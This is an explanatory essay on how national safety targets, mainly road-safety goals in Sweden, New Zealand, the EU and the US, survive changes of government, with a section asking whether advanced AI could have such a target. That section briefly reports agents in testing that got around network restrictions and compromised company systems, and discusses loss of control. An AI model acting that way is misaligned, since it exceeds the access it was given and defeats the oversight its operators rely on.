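# National safety targets for advanced AI that can outlast a change of government

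## What is a national safety target, and what does it mean for one to survive?

A safety target is a public commitment by a government to bring a stated harm or risk down to a stated level, usually by a stated date. Road deaths are the most common subject. The engineering consultancy WSP's *Effectiveness of Targets for Road Safety* (2020), written for the British transport department, cites a World Health Organization count of 108 countries with a target for cutting road casualties, and estimates that 85% of the world's population lives in a country that has one. Governments have also set targets for suicides, deaths at work and accidents at nuclear reactors. Some targets have lasted through many ministers and several changes of governing party, while others disappeared after a single election.

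No country appears to have a target of this kind for advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the agents built on them. Whether a country could have one, and whether it would last, depends partly on the definitions of "target" and "lasting".

### The parts of a target

Imagine a country where house fires kill 200 people a year. In 2030 its government announces that by 2060 nobody should die in a house fire, and it promises to cut deaths to 100 a year by 2040. Every autumn, inspectors visit a random sample of homes and count how many have a working smoke alarm. The national fire authority is responsible for the whole effort. Each spring the minister has to give parliament the latest figures and explain them.

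A long-term goal is the end state a government aims for, such as zero fire deaths by 2060. The goal is often zero, and its date is often distant or unspecified. An interim target is a dated, numerical step towards that end state, such as 100 deaths by 2040. The government needs both. "Zero by 2060" is of little use to a fire chief drawing up next year's budget, and most of the politicians who announced it will have retired by then. But a target of 100 on its own looks as though the country would be content with 100 deaths. PIARC's *Long-term Goal*, a chapter of the World Road Association's safety manual, recommends the same pairing for roads, with successive interim targets leading to zero.

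The two numbers usually come from different people. The European Commission's *Quantitative road safety targets* describes good practice as a long-term goal set from the top down and interim targets set from the bottom up, each lasting seven to ten years and based on estimates of what particular measures will achieve. WSP recommends a similar process, in which politicians name the reduction they want, and officials list measures, estimate the benefit of each, and adjust the list until the total matches that reduction. Suppose the fire authority thinks that alarms in every home would save 60 lives a year and fire-resistant furniture another 25. That leaves 115 deaths, so the government must either find a further measure or admit that its target is really 115.

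An indicator is a regularly measured quantity that shows progress. It can be the harm itself, here the number of deaths, or something known to cause or prevent the harm, here the share of homes with a working alarm. The second kind is useful because figures for deaths arrive late and vary from year to year, while the alarm figure starts to move as soon as the programme does. This kind of indicator is easy to confuse with a count of activity. In road safety, the European Commission separates "intermediate outcomes", such as seatbelt-wearing rates and average speeds, from "outputs", such as the number of police operations. The fire authority could hand out a million alarms (an output) and find that a third were never installed. WSP also counts something as a safety performance indicator only if it has a quantitative relationship to casualties. This condition is hard to meet, since someone must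 have shown that more working alarms mean fewer deaths.

A target also needs someone to answer for it. Guidance from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) recommends one public target plus a separate one for each agency involved. The road authority might answer for cars that leave the road, for example, and the police for crashes involving alcohol. Without separate targets, each agency can blame another when the public target is missed. The reporting duty also helps with accountability, because the responsible body has to discuss a bad year in public. Some governments add an independent reviewer, outside ministers' direct control, that advises on the target or reports publicly on progress.

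The European Commission says of targets without money or a programme that "a purely symbolic target has no value." This is perhaps a little harsh, because the opposition can still use an unfunded promise to criticise a minister.

### The legal forms

Our invented government could have put its goal in a strategy paper. A ministry publishes such a paper, and the next minister can replace it or let it expire. Britain's road casualty targets, for example, ran out in 2010 and the government did not renew them. The European Union's road safety goals are also set out in policy documents, and *What does EU road safety policy look like?*, from the Dutch road safety research institute SWOV, explains that member states may set their own targets or none at all.

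Or parliament could have passed a resolution, a vote in which it states its view without making law. A resolution puts members on record but generally can't be enforced in court. Resolutions can still be hard to pass. In November 2021, shortly after US officials had recorded their largest ever six-month rise in road deaths, campaigners were asking Congress to adopt a resolution with a national goal of ending traffic deaths by 2050. Streetsblog USA, in *Almost No One in Congress Has Signed Onto National ‘Vision Zero’ Pledge* (2021), reported that fewer than 10% of members of Congress and 13% of senators had signed on.

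A government that wants to remove a target set in statute must find the votes for a new law and defend the change in debate. The statute can also create the responsible body and require the minister to report. Whether a court will act if the country misses the target depends on how the drafters worded the duty. In most countries, an ordinary majority can repeal the entire statute.

The last possibility is a policy statement from a regulator. Here the fire authority, using its existing powers, announces what level of risk it will aim for and how it will use that level in its decisions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its safety goals for reactors this way in 1986. Such a statement is not normally a binding rule. It has some protection from elections if the regulator is independent of ministers, but less once a government has appointed new people to run it.

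Entrenchment is any device that makes a commitment harder for a later government to undo. Legal strength is a poor guide to which commitments last, even though a statute offers the most entrenchment on paper. Sweden's goal of zero road deaths, still in place, rests on a decision that parliament took by a large majority in 1997, according to *Origin and Background Vision Zero* by Trafikverket, the Swedish Transport Administration. The agency's *How dreams can become reality* describes the goal as "not a matter of a law or any government decree".

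### Four levels of survival

Suppose an election in 2034 brings a new party to power in the country with the house fires. In the first week, the new minister says the country remains committed to ending deaths from house fires, so the wording of the goal has survived. Two years later, the minister's new strategy lowers the level of ambition by moving the date for reaching 100 deaths from 2040 to 2050. The next budget abolishes the autumn survey of smoke alarms, the fire authority loses the staff who ran the programme, and the spring report to parliament shrinks to a paragraph in the ministry's annual review. The country has now lost much of the machinery, meaning the bodies, staff, money, surveys and reports used to pursue the goal. Deaths had fallen to 160 a year but slowly rise back to 185, so the results have not lasted either. During all this time, nobody in parliament has voted against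 the goal, and the ministry could still truthfully say that the country has it.

The levels can also diverge in other ways. A government might scrap the slogan because its opponents coined it, but keep the inspectors and the survey under a new name, and deaths would go on falling. This is a better outcome for residents. Deaths can also fall when the other levels have failed, for example because fewer people smoke in bed, so a falling death count does not prove that the target has survived.

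Real cases are usually mixed. The European Commission's *Final outcome targets* describes a country that resolved in 1997 to halve its road deaths by 2005, but made a poor start and moved the date to 2010, weakening its near-term target. In 2001 it adopted a more ambitious long-term goal that nobody should die or suffer serious injury on its roads.

The EU as a whole has kept both the wording and the ambition of its road safety target, under which member states aim to halve road deaths between 2019 and 2030 and come close to eliminating them by 2050. According to the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of the EU Road Safety Policy Framework* (2026), about 19,900 people died on EU roads in 2024, 12% fewer than in 2019, and only seven member states are on course for the 2030 target. The Commission says deaths need to fall by 4.6% a year to meet it, but they fell by 2% in 2024.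 Because progress has been too slow, they would now have to fall by roughly 9% every year until 2030. The institutions for pursuing the target exist, but the Commission reports too few traffic police, many countries without a dedicated road safety budget, and responsibilities split between administrations that do not coordinate.

Machinery is probably the most useful of the four levels to watch, because a government can keep the wording without any effort and problems can take years to appear in the results.

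### Bipartisan and cross-party support

"Bipartisan" is mainly an American word for something that both Republicans and Democrats support. It can be used even when few members of each party are named as supporters. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, calls the Great American AI Act bipartisan and names one sponsor from each party, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. "Cross-party" is the usual term in countries with more than two parties. It can mean a signed agreement between party leaders or a letter from a dozen backbenchers, so it helps to ask which parties are involved, how many of their members support it, and whether their leaders do.

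Wide support on the day of a vote also doesn't guarantee continuing support. Suppose 180 of the 200 members of our invented parliament vote for a Home Fires Act in 2030. At that point the Act only states a goal of saving lives, and it costs almost nothing. In 2035 the fire authority uses it to make landlords replace old wiring, rents go up, and one of the parties that voted for the Act campaigns against the "wiring tax". Its members may not feel inconsistent, since they voted for fewer deaths. Many of the legislators from 2030 have also left parliament by then.

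Road safety has a problem similar to the wiring tax. The European Commission lists public resistance to speed cameras, lower limits and tougher penalties among the obstacles to its 2030 target, and says people have set fire to cameras. Evidence of continuing support therefore comes after the original vote, such as when a new government funds the programme or the opposition leaves it alone in its manifesto.

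### Advanced AI and the harms people fear

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text and computer code, instead of one specialised job. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established, defines an AI agent as a computer system that can plan and act on its own towards a goal, using whatever tools it has. The fears about these systems include misuse, accidents and loss of control. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. By 2026 a model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and attackers could use the same skill against power grids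 or hospitals. Agents could also cause accidents in such places, because people have less time to catch the mistakes of a system that acts by itself. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer count on being able to steer an AI system that acts by itself, keep it within limits or shut it down. Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with no human directing the individual steps. The panel's brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. Bengio and colleagues had written in February that current systems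 lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but they meant systems outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. People stopped the agents in this incident, so it did not fit that description.

The case for a goal that outlasts one government rests mostly on timing. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that by the time good evidence on a risk exists, it may be too late to act on it, so the government that could have prevented a harm may be out of office when the harm arrives. The panel also cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that pace held through a four-year term, the length would double between seven and twelve times before the next election. This speed is also a reason for caution, because Bengio and colleagues note that acting too early can entrench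 measures that do not work. A long-term goal that names the harm to prevent and leaves the methods open would carry less of that risk than a rule about particular safeguards. Some governments have begun to state such aims. In September 2026, as dpa-AFX reported in *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, 22 countries declared that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". That describes a condition to preserve, but to turn it into a safety target, a government would still have to choose a level of harm or risk, an indicator and somebody to answer for the result.

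## Why do later governments keep or drop what earlier ones promised?

A government may drop a predecessor's promise because it disagrees with the policy. It may also drop one of its own, even with the same ministers and aims, because keeping it no longer serves those aims. Economists call this second problem time inconsistency, and elections make it worse.

### Cheap to make, costly to keep

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses, paying for defences is better than letting the houses flood. Builders expect this, so they build. The background paper for Kydland and Prescott's Nobel Prize (2004) gives tax rates and monetary policy as other examples.

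Suppose the country in the earlier house-fire example has a Home Fires Act of 2030 that forbids landlords, starting in 2035, to rent out any flat with old wiring, and that there are 100,000 such flats. Rewiring a flat during an ordinary renovation costs the landlord $2,000 and prevents $3,000 of harm, mostly to tenants and neighbours. Rewiring it in a rush in 2035, with tenants to rehouse, costs $5,000.

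If every landlord rewires early, the country is $100 million better off. If they all wait, the government can either enforce the ban in 2035, which costs $500 million and brings $300 million of benefits, or postpone it and lose nothing further. Postponing is better by $200 million. Landlords can work this out in 2030, so they wait, and the country ends up with old wiring and no ban even though nobody in government has changed their mind.

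Landlords may put off rewiring even if they aren't certain that the government will give way. Waiting risks a bill of $5,000, so spending $2,000 now is worthwhile only if the chance of enforcement is above 40%. An opposition pledge to scrap the "wiring tax" could push that chance below 40% years before the election. Fewer landlords would then rewire, and the ban would be more expensive for the next government to enforce, whoever won. Doubt about whether a promise will survive is therefore partly self-fulfilling.

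One remedy is entrenchment. If postponing the ban would cost the government more than $200 million, say in damages that a court would award to tenants, enforcing it becomes the better choice in 2035. Landlords know this and rewire early, so the government never pays the damages. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, such a rule need not be rigid, since it can set out in advance how policy will respond to different circumstances. The Act could extend the deadline by a fixed formula if electricians were scarce. But nobody in 2030 can list every circumstance that might arise, and the rule would still bind the government if someone invented a cheap device that made old wiring safe.

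The government could instead pay landlords to rewire now. If landlords think there is a 20% chance of enforcement, waiting costs them $1,000 on average, and a grant of slightly more than $1,000 per flat would persuade them. The grants would take about $100 million from the 2030 budget, and the ministers who made the promise would have to find that money.

Politicians usually prefer to announce a benefit and leave their successors to impose the cost. Parts of the US Affordable Care Act of 2010, the health insurance law known as Obamacare, worked this way. Congress put off a tax on expensive employer health plans for years and then repealed it in 2019, before anyone had paid it. Scheffler (2024) calls such lost provisions the law's "ghosts" and traces them partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which choices that help a bill pass can make it easier to undo.

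### Who defends a policy once it exists

Governments break promises less often than time inconsistency would suggest, partly because of policy feedback, in which a policy, once in force, changes the politics around it. The political scientist Paul Pierson made this case in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), which compares the United States under Ronald Reagan with Britain under Margaret Thatcher. Both leaders cut social spending much less than they hoped, because pensions and benefits had created large groups of people who stood to lose from cuts.

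Ragusa, in *Undoing Past Policies*, adds two reasons why repeal is hard in the United States. First, legislators can adjust a new bill and trade votes until enough of them agree, but a repeal usually offers a yes or no choice between the law and whatever came before it. Second, the party that passed the law treats it as part of its reputation and will defend it even if it works badly. Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead sorted every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years into five types, and repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber.

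I would be wary of carrying the feedback argument straight over to safety.

Pensioners know exactly how much they would lose from a cut, but the people a wiring rule will save from a fire can't tell who they are, even afterwards. Repealing a pension hurts an organised group and helps taxpayers only slightly, which protects pensions. Those same incentives would work against the wiring rule, because repealing it helps landlords a lot and only slightly raises the risk for each tenant.

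The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or are spread across many. Researchers have since applied this scheme to Sweden's zero-deaths goal. Wilson mainly explained how policies come about, so the remarks below on later years extend his argument.

| Benefits | Costs | Wilson's name | A safety rule of this kind | What to expect |
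| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread | Spread | Majoritarian | Drivers must wear seatbelts | Passes once the public accepts the idea, and few people organise against it later |
| Concentrated | Spread | Client | Every home must buy an alarm that only two firms make | Passes quietly and lasts, even if it saves few lives |
| Spread | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial | Carmakers must meet crash standards | Passes after a scandal or a campaign, and weakens when attention fades |
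| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group | Employers must protect workers from a toxic dust | Unions and employers bargain, and the balance shifts with the government |

"Entrepreneurial" refers to someone who mobilises a public that would otherwise not organise, as the campaigner Ralph Nader did over the safety of American cars in the 1960s. A safety target tends to start in the majoritarian row, because "nobody should die in a house fire" promises something to everyone without making anyone in particular pay. It moves to the entrepreneurial row when the fire authority decides that landlords must pay.

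*Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) studies American reforms that served the general public at the expense of organised interests. These reforms were still vulnerable after they passed, because the interests that had lost remained active in Washington after the public stopped paying attention. The reforms that lasted had broken up the old arrangements and led firms to invest on the assumption that the new ones would stay. After Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it closed the board that had set fares, while airlines rebuilt their routes and new carriers entered the market. Within a few years there was no united industry asking for the old system back. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 swapped tax breaks for lower rates, but the same committees kept the power to grant new breaks and used it.

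In the wiring example, the landlords who have already spent $2,000 have a reason to defend the ban, since repeal would spare their competitors the same expense. *Persistent Unilateral Action*, a mathematical model of presidential power, describes a related mechanism in which a president's order strengthens a weak interest group, whose influence then softens opposition to the policy.

Feedback also has limits. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, argued that political scientists had paid too little attention to how fragile inherited commitments are. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, a recent test, gave companies large subsidies for clean energy, many in Republican districts, and 18 House Republicans asked their leader not to repeal its energy tax credits "prematurely". Ragusa thought the Act had a good chance of surviving. Congress did not repeal the whole Act, but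 in July 2025 it ended many of the credits early.

### How long laws, programmes and orders last

Several researchers have used survival analysis, a method from medicine, to measure how long laws last. It estimates the chance that a law in force at the start of a period will end during it, called the hazard, and tests which conditions raise or lower that chance.

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) followed all 2,059 federal programmes that the United States set up between 1971 and 2003. The University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that they found high rates of cuts, changes and closures, and higher rates when control of Congress changed parties. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Patashnik summarised the annual risk of a programme ending or changing form as 4 to 5% during its first ten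 years. If that rate is right, between a third and two-fifths of programmes end or change form within a decade.

LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010) shows that, in Ragusa's 2010 study of landmark laws, the risk of repeal rises for about five Congresses, or ten years, and then declines. The delay makes sense because opponents need time to win enough seats. The Affordable Care Act came closest to repeal in Congress in 2017, seven years after it passed. So a target that survives its first change of government may face a greater risk of being dropped at a later one.

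The later decline is harder to interpret. Laws may become more entrenched as they age, or the weaker ones may be dropped first, leaving those that were always more durable. *How long do policy changes matter* summarises a study that partly avoids this problem by comparing US state referendums since 1900 that passed or failed by less than 2.5 percentage points. The two groups should have been similar on polling day. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. Passing a policy therefore had a large effect of its own, even when barely half the voters supported it.

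In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, Ragusa and Birkhead studied the most dramatic reversals by searching newspapers and reference books, and found 89 major repeals by Congress between 1877 and 2012. That is about two every three years, so their estimates rest on few cases. The best predictors of repeal were the majority party's ideological unity and its recent return from a long time out of power, and each strengthened the effect of the other. In *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) report that when Republicans took both chambers in 1995, a one-standard-deviation rise in their unity would have roughly tripled the chance of repeal. For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, greater unity made no difference. Ragusa also found little sign that Congress repeals laws because they work badly, so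 good results may do little to protect a safety target.

The Republican majorities of the late 1990s repealed the national speed limit after about 21 years, the main federal welfare programme for poor families after about 61, and the Glass-Steagall rules separating ordinary banking from investment banking after about 66. Laws become less likely to be repealed in any given year as they age, but the risk adds up over the years.

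There is less agreement on whether broad support at the start helps a law last. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that Congress is more likely to amend significant laws written by diverse coalitions than those written by strong, unified ones. They suggest that unified coalitions are better able to protect what they want. This conflicts with the usual advice to seek consensus, but amendments can strengthen a law as well as weaken it. *The roots of legislative durability*, a dissertation covering all 268,935 provisions of federal law from 1789 to 2012, supports the opposite view, since the most durable provisions had gone through lengthy deliberation and usually several committees.

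Executive orders, a president's written instructions to the government, should be the easiest commitments to break because the next president can revoke them alone, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's order on AI in January 2025. Yet *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript, found that half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 were never altered, while presidents later revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%. An earlier paper, *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower 2017), used survival analysis on orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013, and found that an order's features and the later political climate both affect how long it lasts.

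Lowande and Poznansky's *Executive Action that Lasts* corrected errors in Thrower's data, including 65 revocations credited to the wrong president, and found that the estimated effect of most political conditions could change sign depending on which other variables were included. The most robust result was that presidents are more likely to revoke orders from predecessors they disagree with. Counting revocations can also mislead, because a single order by Reagan in 1986 accounts for about 23% of all the revocations in the original data, and the White House described everything it revoked as "obsolete or inactive".

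Lowande and Poznansky also found that presidents were less likely to revoke orders whose effects are hard to reverse, such as those that transfer land or move equipment. Revoking such an order may also achieve little. In 2015 Barack Obama recalled certain military vehicles and weapons from local police forces, and the Defense Department scrapped much of what came back. Trump cancelled the policy in 2017, but the scrapped vehicles could not be returned.

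### Parliamentary systems

Almost all of these numbers come from the United States, where a repeal normally needs the House, the Senate and the president. In a parliamentary system with one majority party, the government can usually pass a repeal whenever it likes. Two of the standard American variables, divided government and the ideological distance between the chambers, often have no close equivalent there. The hazard rates are therefore unlikely to transfer. In a coalition government, a small partner can sometimes block a repeal that the largest party wants. For a goal that rests on a ministry's strategy paper, executive orders are probably a closer comparison than statutes.

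The findings about parties may apply better outside the United States. A united party that returns after many years in opposition is unusual in Congress but common in parliaments, and it arrives with the same backlog of policies to undo. Pierson found that mature programmes in Britain mostly survived Thatcher, although she had a large majority and few formal obstacles. He argued that a government with all the power also takes all the blame. Thatcher's government did cut back the state earnings-related pension, which had started only in 1978 and which few people were yet drawing much from.

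None of these studies counted safety targets. Britain's road casualty targets lapsed in the year that a Conservative-led coalition replaced Labour, which had governed for 13 years. The timing fits the pattern that Ragusa and Birkhead found in Congress, but a list of repeals would not include the lapse, because the new government only had to let the targets expire.

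## Why has Sweden kept its zero-deaths goal while New Zealand dropped its own?

Britain let its road casualty targets run out, but New Zealand's government deliberately ended its own. In October 2024 the transport minister replaced Road to Zero, a strategy less than five years old whose long-term goal was no deaths or serious injuries on the roads. Sweden adopted the same goal in 1997 and has kept it through changes of government between left and right in 2006, 2014 and 2022.

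Sweden and New Zealand are useful to compare because they share some features that would otherwise be obvious explanations for the different outcomes. Both elect a single-chamber parliament by proportional representation, and both usually have coalition or minority governments. Neither wrote its goal into a statute.

### How Sweden arrived at zero

In January 1995 Ines Uusmann, the minister responsible for transport, visited the national road administration, Vägverket, and asked how many road deaths Sweden should aim for in the long run. Claes Tingvall, the agency's new director of road safety, answered "zero". Road administrations at the time weighed deaths against travel time and economic benefit, and a target of zero put safety above both. Uusmann had worked partly on occupational safety, where an employer may not trade workers' lives for profit, and she asked to hear more. That evening,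 Tingvall recalled, the head of Vägverket told him that a safety director who talked about zero would probably not stay long.

Tingvall started from the fact that people make mistakes. A driver who looks away for a second will sometimes cross into oncoming traffic, and no campaign will stop this entirely. The driver dies if the crash involves more energy than a body can absorb, and whoever builds the road has a large influence on how much energy that is. Tingvall had recently seen a study of roundabouts, which cut the risk of death for people in cars by more than 90% compared with ordinary junctions but hardly affected crashes with minor injuries. Drivers still hit each other, but at lower speeds and less dangerous angles.

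His team turned this into a table of speeds at which people could survive a crash, assuming a safe car and a sober driver wearing a seatbelt: 30 km/h where cars mix with pedestrians, 50 km/h at ordinary junctions, 70 km/h on roads without a median barrier, and 100 km/h or more with one. A road agency could choose between lower limits and better roads. Johan Lindberg, who drafted the ministry's proposal, wrote that speed limits should follow the safety standard of roads and vehicles. Drivers could read that as a promise of faster travel, and nobody objected. Tingvall's team had a cheap way to keep the promise, a three-lane road with two lanes in one direction, one in the other and a narrow flexible barrier between them.

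Uusmann's ministry spent the next two years gathering support. According to Trafikverket, Vägverket's successor, Vägverket ran inquiries with the police, the local authorities' association and NTF, a voluntary road safety society, and the ministry held two large seminars. The ministry sent the resulting memorandum out for comment and then wrote Bill 1996/97:137. VTI, the state's transport research institute, objected that zero would be a poor use of society's resources because it put one good above all others. But most replies were positive, and Trafikverket writes that Vision Zero, as Tingvall's group had named the idea, "never became party policy".

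### The vote of 9 October 1997

Accounts differ on how Sweden's parliament adopted the goal. Some say the decision was unanimous, others say it passed by acclamation, and Trafikverket says it had a large majority. None of these descriptions exactly matches the parliament's minutes (Riksdagen, 1997).

"Unanimous" is the most accurate description of how Sweden's parliament adopted the zero-deaths goal, in the sense that no party opposed it. Members counted votes on only two objections to the transport committee's report. The Moderates, the main conservative party, wanted lower taxes on heavier cars, which they considered safer, and lost by 218 to 66. The Greens wanted changes to the existing road safety goals and lost by 271 to 15, which may be where the description "large majority" comes from. Members decided a third objection, about permits for dangerous goods, by a standing vote. Everything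 else in the report passed without a count, apparently including the goal. The minutes use "acclamation" for other items that day but not for the goal.

The debate shows that the parties thought they were agreeing to a general direction. Birgitta Wistrand of the Moderates backed the goal but wanted an estimate of its cost. She said that human lives were priceless but that the country still could not pay just any price. Elisa Abascal Reyes of the Greens feared that the vision would come to nothing without interim targets. Lena Sandlin, speaking for the governing Social Democrats, gave both much the same answer, that the bill was about direction and concrete proposals would come later.

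Before parliament adopted Vision Zero, Vägverket had already planned to cut the number of driving test locations from 138 to 43, a figure it later raised to 66. Wistrand complained that the agency had used Vision Zero to justify the cuts. All parties on the committee agreed that the plan should wait for an inquiry into driver training, so on the day parliament adopted the goal, it also halted one of the first unpopular measures that officials had tried to take in the name of Vision Zero.

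### Missing the targets and keeping the goal

In spring 1998 parliament added an interim target of cutting road deaths by at least half by 2007, from 537 in 1996 to about 270. The government also set a target for 2000, which Riksdagen's *Trafiksäkerhet m.m* of 1999/2000 gives as at most 400 deaths. The actual number that year was 591.

Parliament had promised to halve road deaths from a starting point that was already unusually low. Deaths had fallen from 904 in 1989 to 537 in 1996, and more than half of that drop came between mid-1993 and mid-1994, when the yearly count went from 762 to 551. In an early review, Trafikverket notes that petrol had become more expensive and traffic had shrunk by 3 to 4% in 1993. Deaths crept up again when traffic recovered.

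Sweden responded to bad road safety figures by restating the goal. The parliament's transport committee did so unanimously in Riksdagen's *Trafiksäkerhet m.m* of 1998/99, *Trafiksäkerhet* of 2000/01 and *Trafiksäkerhet m.m* of 2001/02. The second of these came after deaths and serious injuries had risen for two years.

The unanimity ended in 2004. About 519 people had died in 2003, according to the preliminary count in Trafikverket's *En samlad redovisning av trafiksäkerhetsarbetet*, and halving deaths by 2007 looked out of reach. The committee majority concluded in Riksdagen's *Fortsatt arbete för en säker vägtrafik* that Sweden should respond to slow progress with more effort and keep its goals unchanged. Four opposition parties (the Moderates, Liberals, Christian Democrats and Centre) signed a dissent on goals and priorities. They wrote that Sweden would probably miss its targets, that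 this failure should be taken seriously, and that the country needed safer roads and more police, but they did not ask for a weaker goal.

Two years later those same four parties won the election and formed the government. If they had dropped the goal, the Social Democrats could have quoted the four parties' own complaint against them. In 2007, 471 people died, 12% fewer than in 1996, but the target had been 50% fewer. According to Riksdagen's report for 2007/08, the committee, now with a centre-right majority, regretted the miss and looked forward to a new and ambitious interim target. The new government set a target of at most 220 deaths in 2020, half the level of around 2007. It also kept the zero-deaths goal when it rewrote Sweden's transport objectives in 2009. The goal is now part of a broader objective, described in *Nystart för Nollvisionen* ("A fresh start for Vision Zero"), that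 includes a similar goal for each mode of transport. In 2020, when the pandemic had reduced traffic, 204 people died, and Sweden met an interim target for the first time since 1997.

The goal's wording lasted better than the arrangements for carrying it out. In 2009 and 2010 the government replaced Vägverket and several other bodies with two new agencies, one for rules and inspection and the other, Trafikverket, for building and running roads and railways. Trafikverket admits that it was unclear at first which agency should lead the work towards zero. In 2016 the government renewed its commitment and gave Trafikverket the task. Road deaths numbered 266 in 2010 and averaged 266 a year in 2017–19. The years without a clear leader fall within that plateau, but deaths did not drop straight after 2016 either.

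The current interim target is at most 133 deaths in 2030, half the 2017–19 average. In 2024, 210 people died. Deaths had fallen by about 4% a year since the baseline, and the agencies and organisations behind the 2026–2030 action plan now need a fall of about 7% a year to meet the target. Deaths fell that fast between 1989 and 1996, before the goal existed, but by only about 3% a year from 1996 to 2024. Strong early results therefore can't explain why Sweden kept the goal, though finding out whether Vision Zero saved lives would take a comparison with many other countries.

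### The legal duty that mostly never came

Swedish traffic law placed nearly all of the duty of care on road users. Vision Zero promised to change this. In 1997 the government told parliament that "system designers" should have the ultimate responsibility, meaning everyone who shapes road traffic professionally, from road agencies and carmakers to driving schools and hospitals. If road users broke the rules, the designers would have to find another way to prevent deaths. An inquiry would work out how to put this into law.

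Belin and Tillgren, in *Vision Zero*, followed the promise through official documents from 1997 to 2009. (Matts-Åke Belin worked at Trafikverket, so this is partly an insider's account.) They found that one inquiry after another recommended a legal duty of some kind, and that almost nothing came of it:

| Report | What the inquiry wanted | What the government did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | A new law on the responsibility of all system designers | Left the law aside and studied the idea of an inspectorate |
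| 2002 | A road traffic inspectorate and a clearer legal duty | Opened an inspectorate in 2003 as a unit inside Vägverket, with no law of its own behind it |
| 2007 | A safety duty for national roads first, then for other designers step by step | Went on to plan a single transport agency |
| 2008 | A safety duty for everyone who manages public roads, including municipalities | Created the agency in 2009, without the duty, and closed the inspectorate |

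The instructions for the first of these reports, Regeringen's *Ett gemensamt ansvar för trafiksäkerheten* (2000), also included considering sanctions and a separate inspectorate, so the government had at least contemplated making the duty enforceable.

Sweden ended up with two narrow rules. One required government agencies to buy safe cars. The other, from an EU directive that Sweden had opposed, required member states to manage safety on the main trans-European roads, which make up about 20% of Sweden's national network and carry 62% of its traffic. When the new transport agency proposed extending this duty to all road managers, most of those consulted agreed, but the government refused because of uncertain costs and the burden of regulation. It relied partly on Vägverket, the country's largest road manager, which had called the cost estimates too vague.

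Belin and Tillgren offer four explanations, including the size of the task and conflict of interest. The task was large because "system designer" covered almost everyone except the individual road user, and lawyers struggled to say who owed what to whom. The conflict of interest grew as the duty was narrowed. In Wilson's terms, a duty on all designers is majoritarian, because its costs are spread widely. Each inquiry made the duty easier to write by narrowing it towards road managers, but this made it entrepreneurial, because the costs then fell on a few bodies that knew how to object.

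Sweden briefly had a campaigner of the kind such a reform needs. In 1998 Brittmarie Utterström, the head of NTF, accused Vägverket of causing the deaths of two men in a crash, and the newspaper Expressen took up the cause. The government answered in 1999 with an eleven-point programme that included the first inquiry. The programme also announced an evaluation of NTF's work and its use of government money, which Belin and Tillgren read as a hint that NTF should not criticise the government that funded it. The inspectorate also told Vägverket, its own parent agency, that it lacked a safety culture, and then lost its place in the reorganisation of 2009.

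Their third explanation is that the government had other tools. It paid for barriers and speed cameras, helped fund crash tests that let buyers compare cars, and brought designers together after accidents to agree on remedies. If these tools worked, a law was less urgent. The fourth explanation is events elsewhere, which helped in this case because most of what Sweden did enact came from the EU.

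Belin and Tillgren hesitate to call the outcome a failure, since a norm can take hold before a law does. This is possible, but they did not measure how well the other tools worked, so it is unconfirmed. The missing law may even have helped the goal survive, because it spared municipalities lawsuits over every dangerous bend, which would have given them a strong reason to campaign against Vision Zero. Without the law, the main promise of 1997 survived as a principle, but little of it became binding.

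### New Zealand's Road to Zero

New Zealand prepared its goal in a similar way. The Ministry of Transport worked with five reference groups of more than 100 people from across the transport sector, and the associate transport minister held a summit with local government leaders. Most of the more than 1,000 submissions were broadly supportive. The cabinet approved Road to Zero in November 2019, with an interim target of 40% fewer deaths and serious injuries in 2030 than in 2018. For deaths alone, this meant a fall from about 380 a year to about 230.

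New Zealand's strategy had better arrangements for carrying it out and tracking progress than Sweden's had in 1997. It had a three-year action plan and a line in the transport budget called Road to Zero. A group of ministers reviewed progress every quarter, and the ministry planned ten annual monitoring reports. But parliament did not vote on the goal. The government was a coalition of Labour and New Zealand First, supported by the Greens, and the National Party, the main opposition, had no part in the decision.

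Speed limits soon became the main dispute. A median barrier takes years to plan and build, but a transport agency can put up new speed signs in days, so drivers faced lower limits long before most of the safer roads were built. In 2022 the limit on much of the highway between Napier and Taupō fell from 100 to 80 km/h. As with the wiring rule, people knew when the change burdened them but not when it saved their lives.

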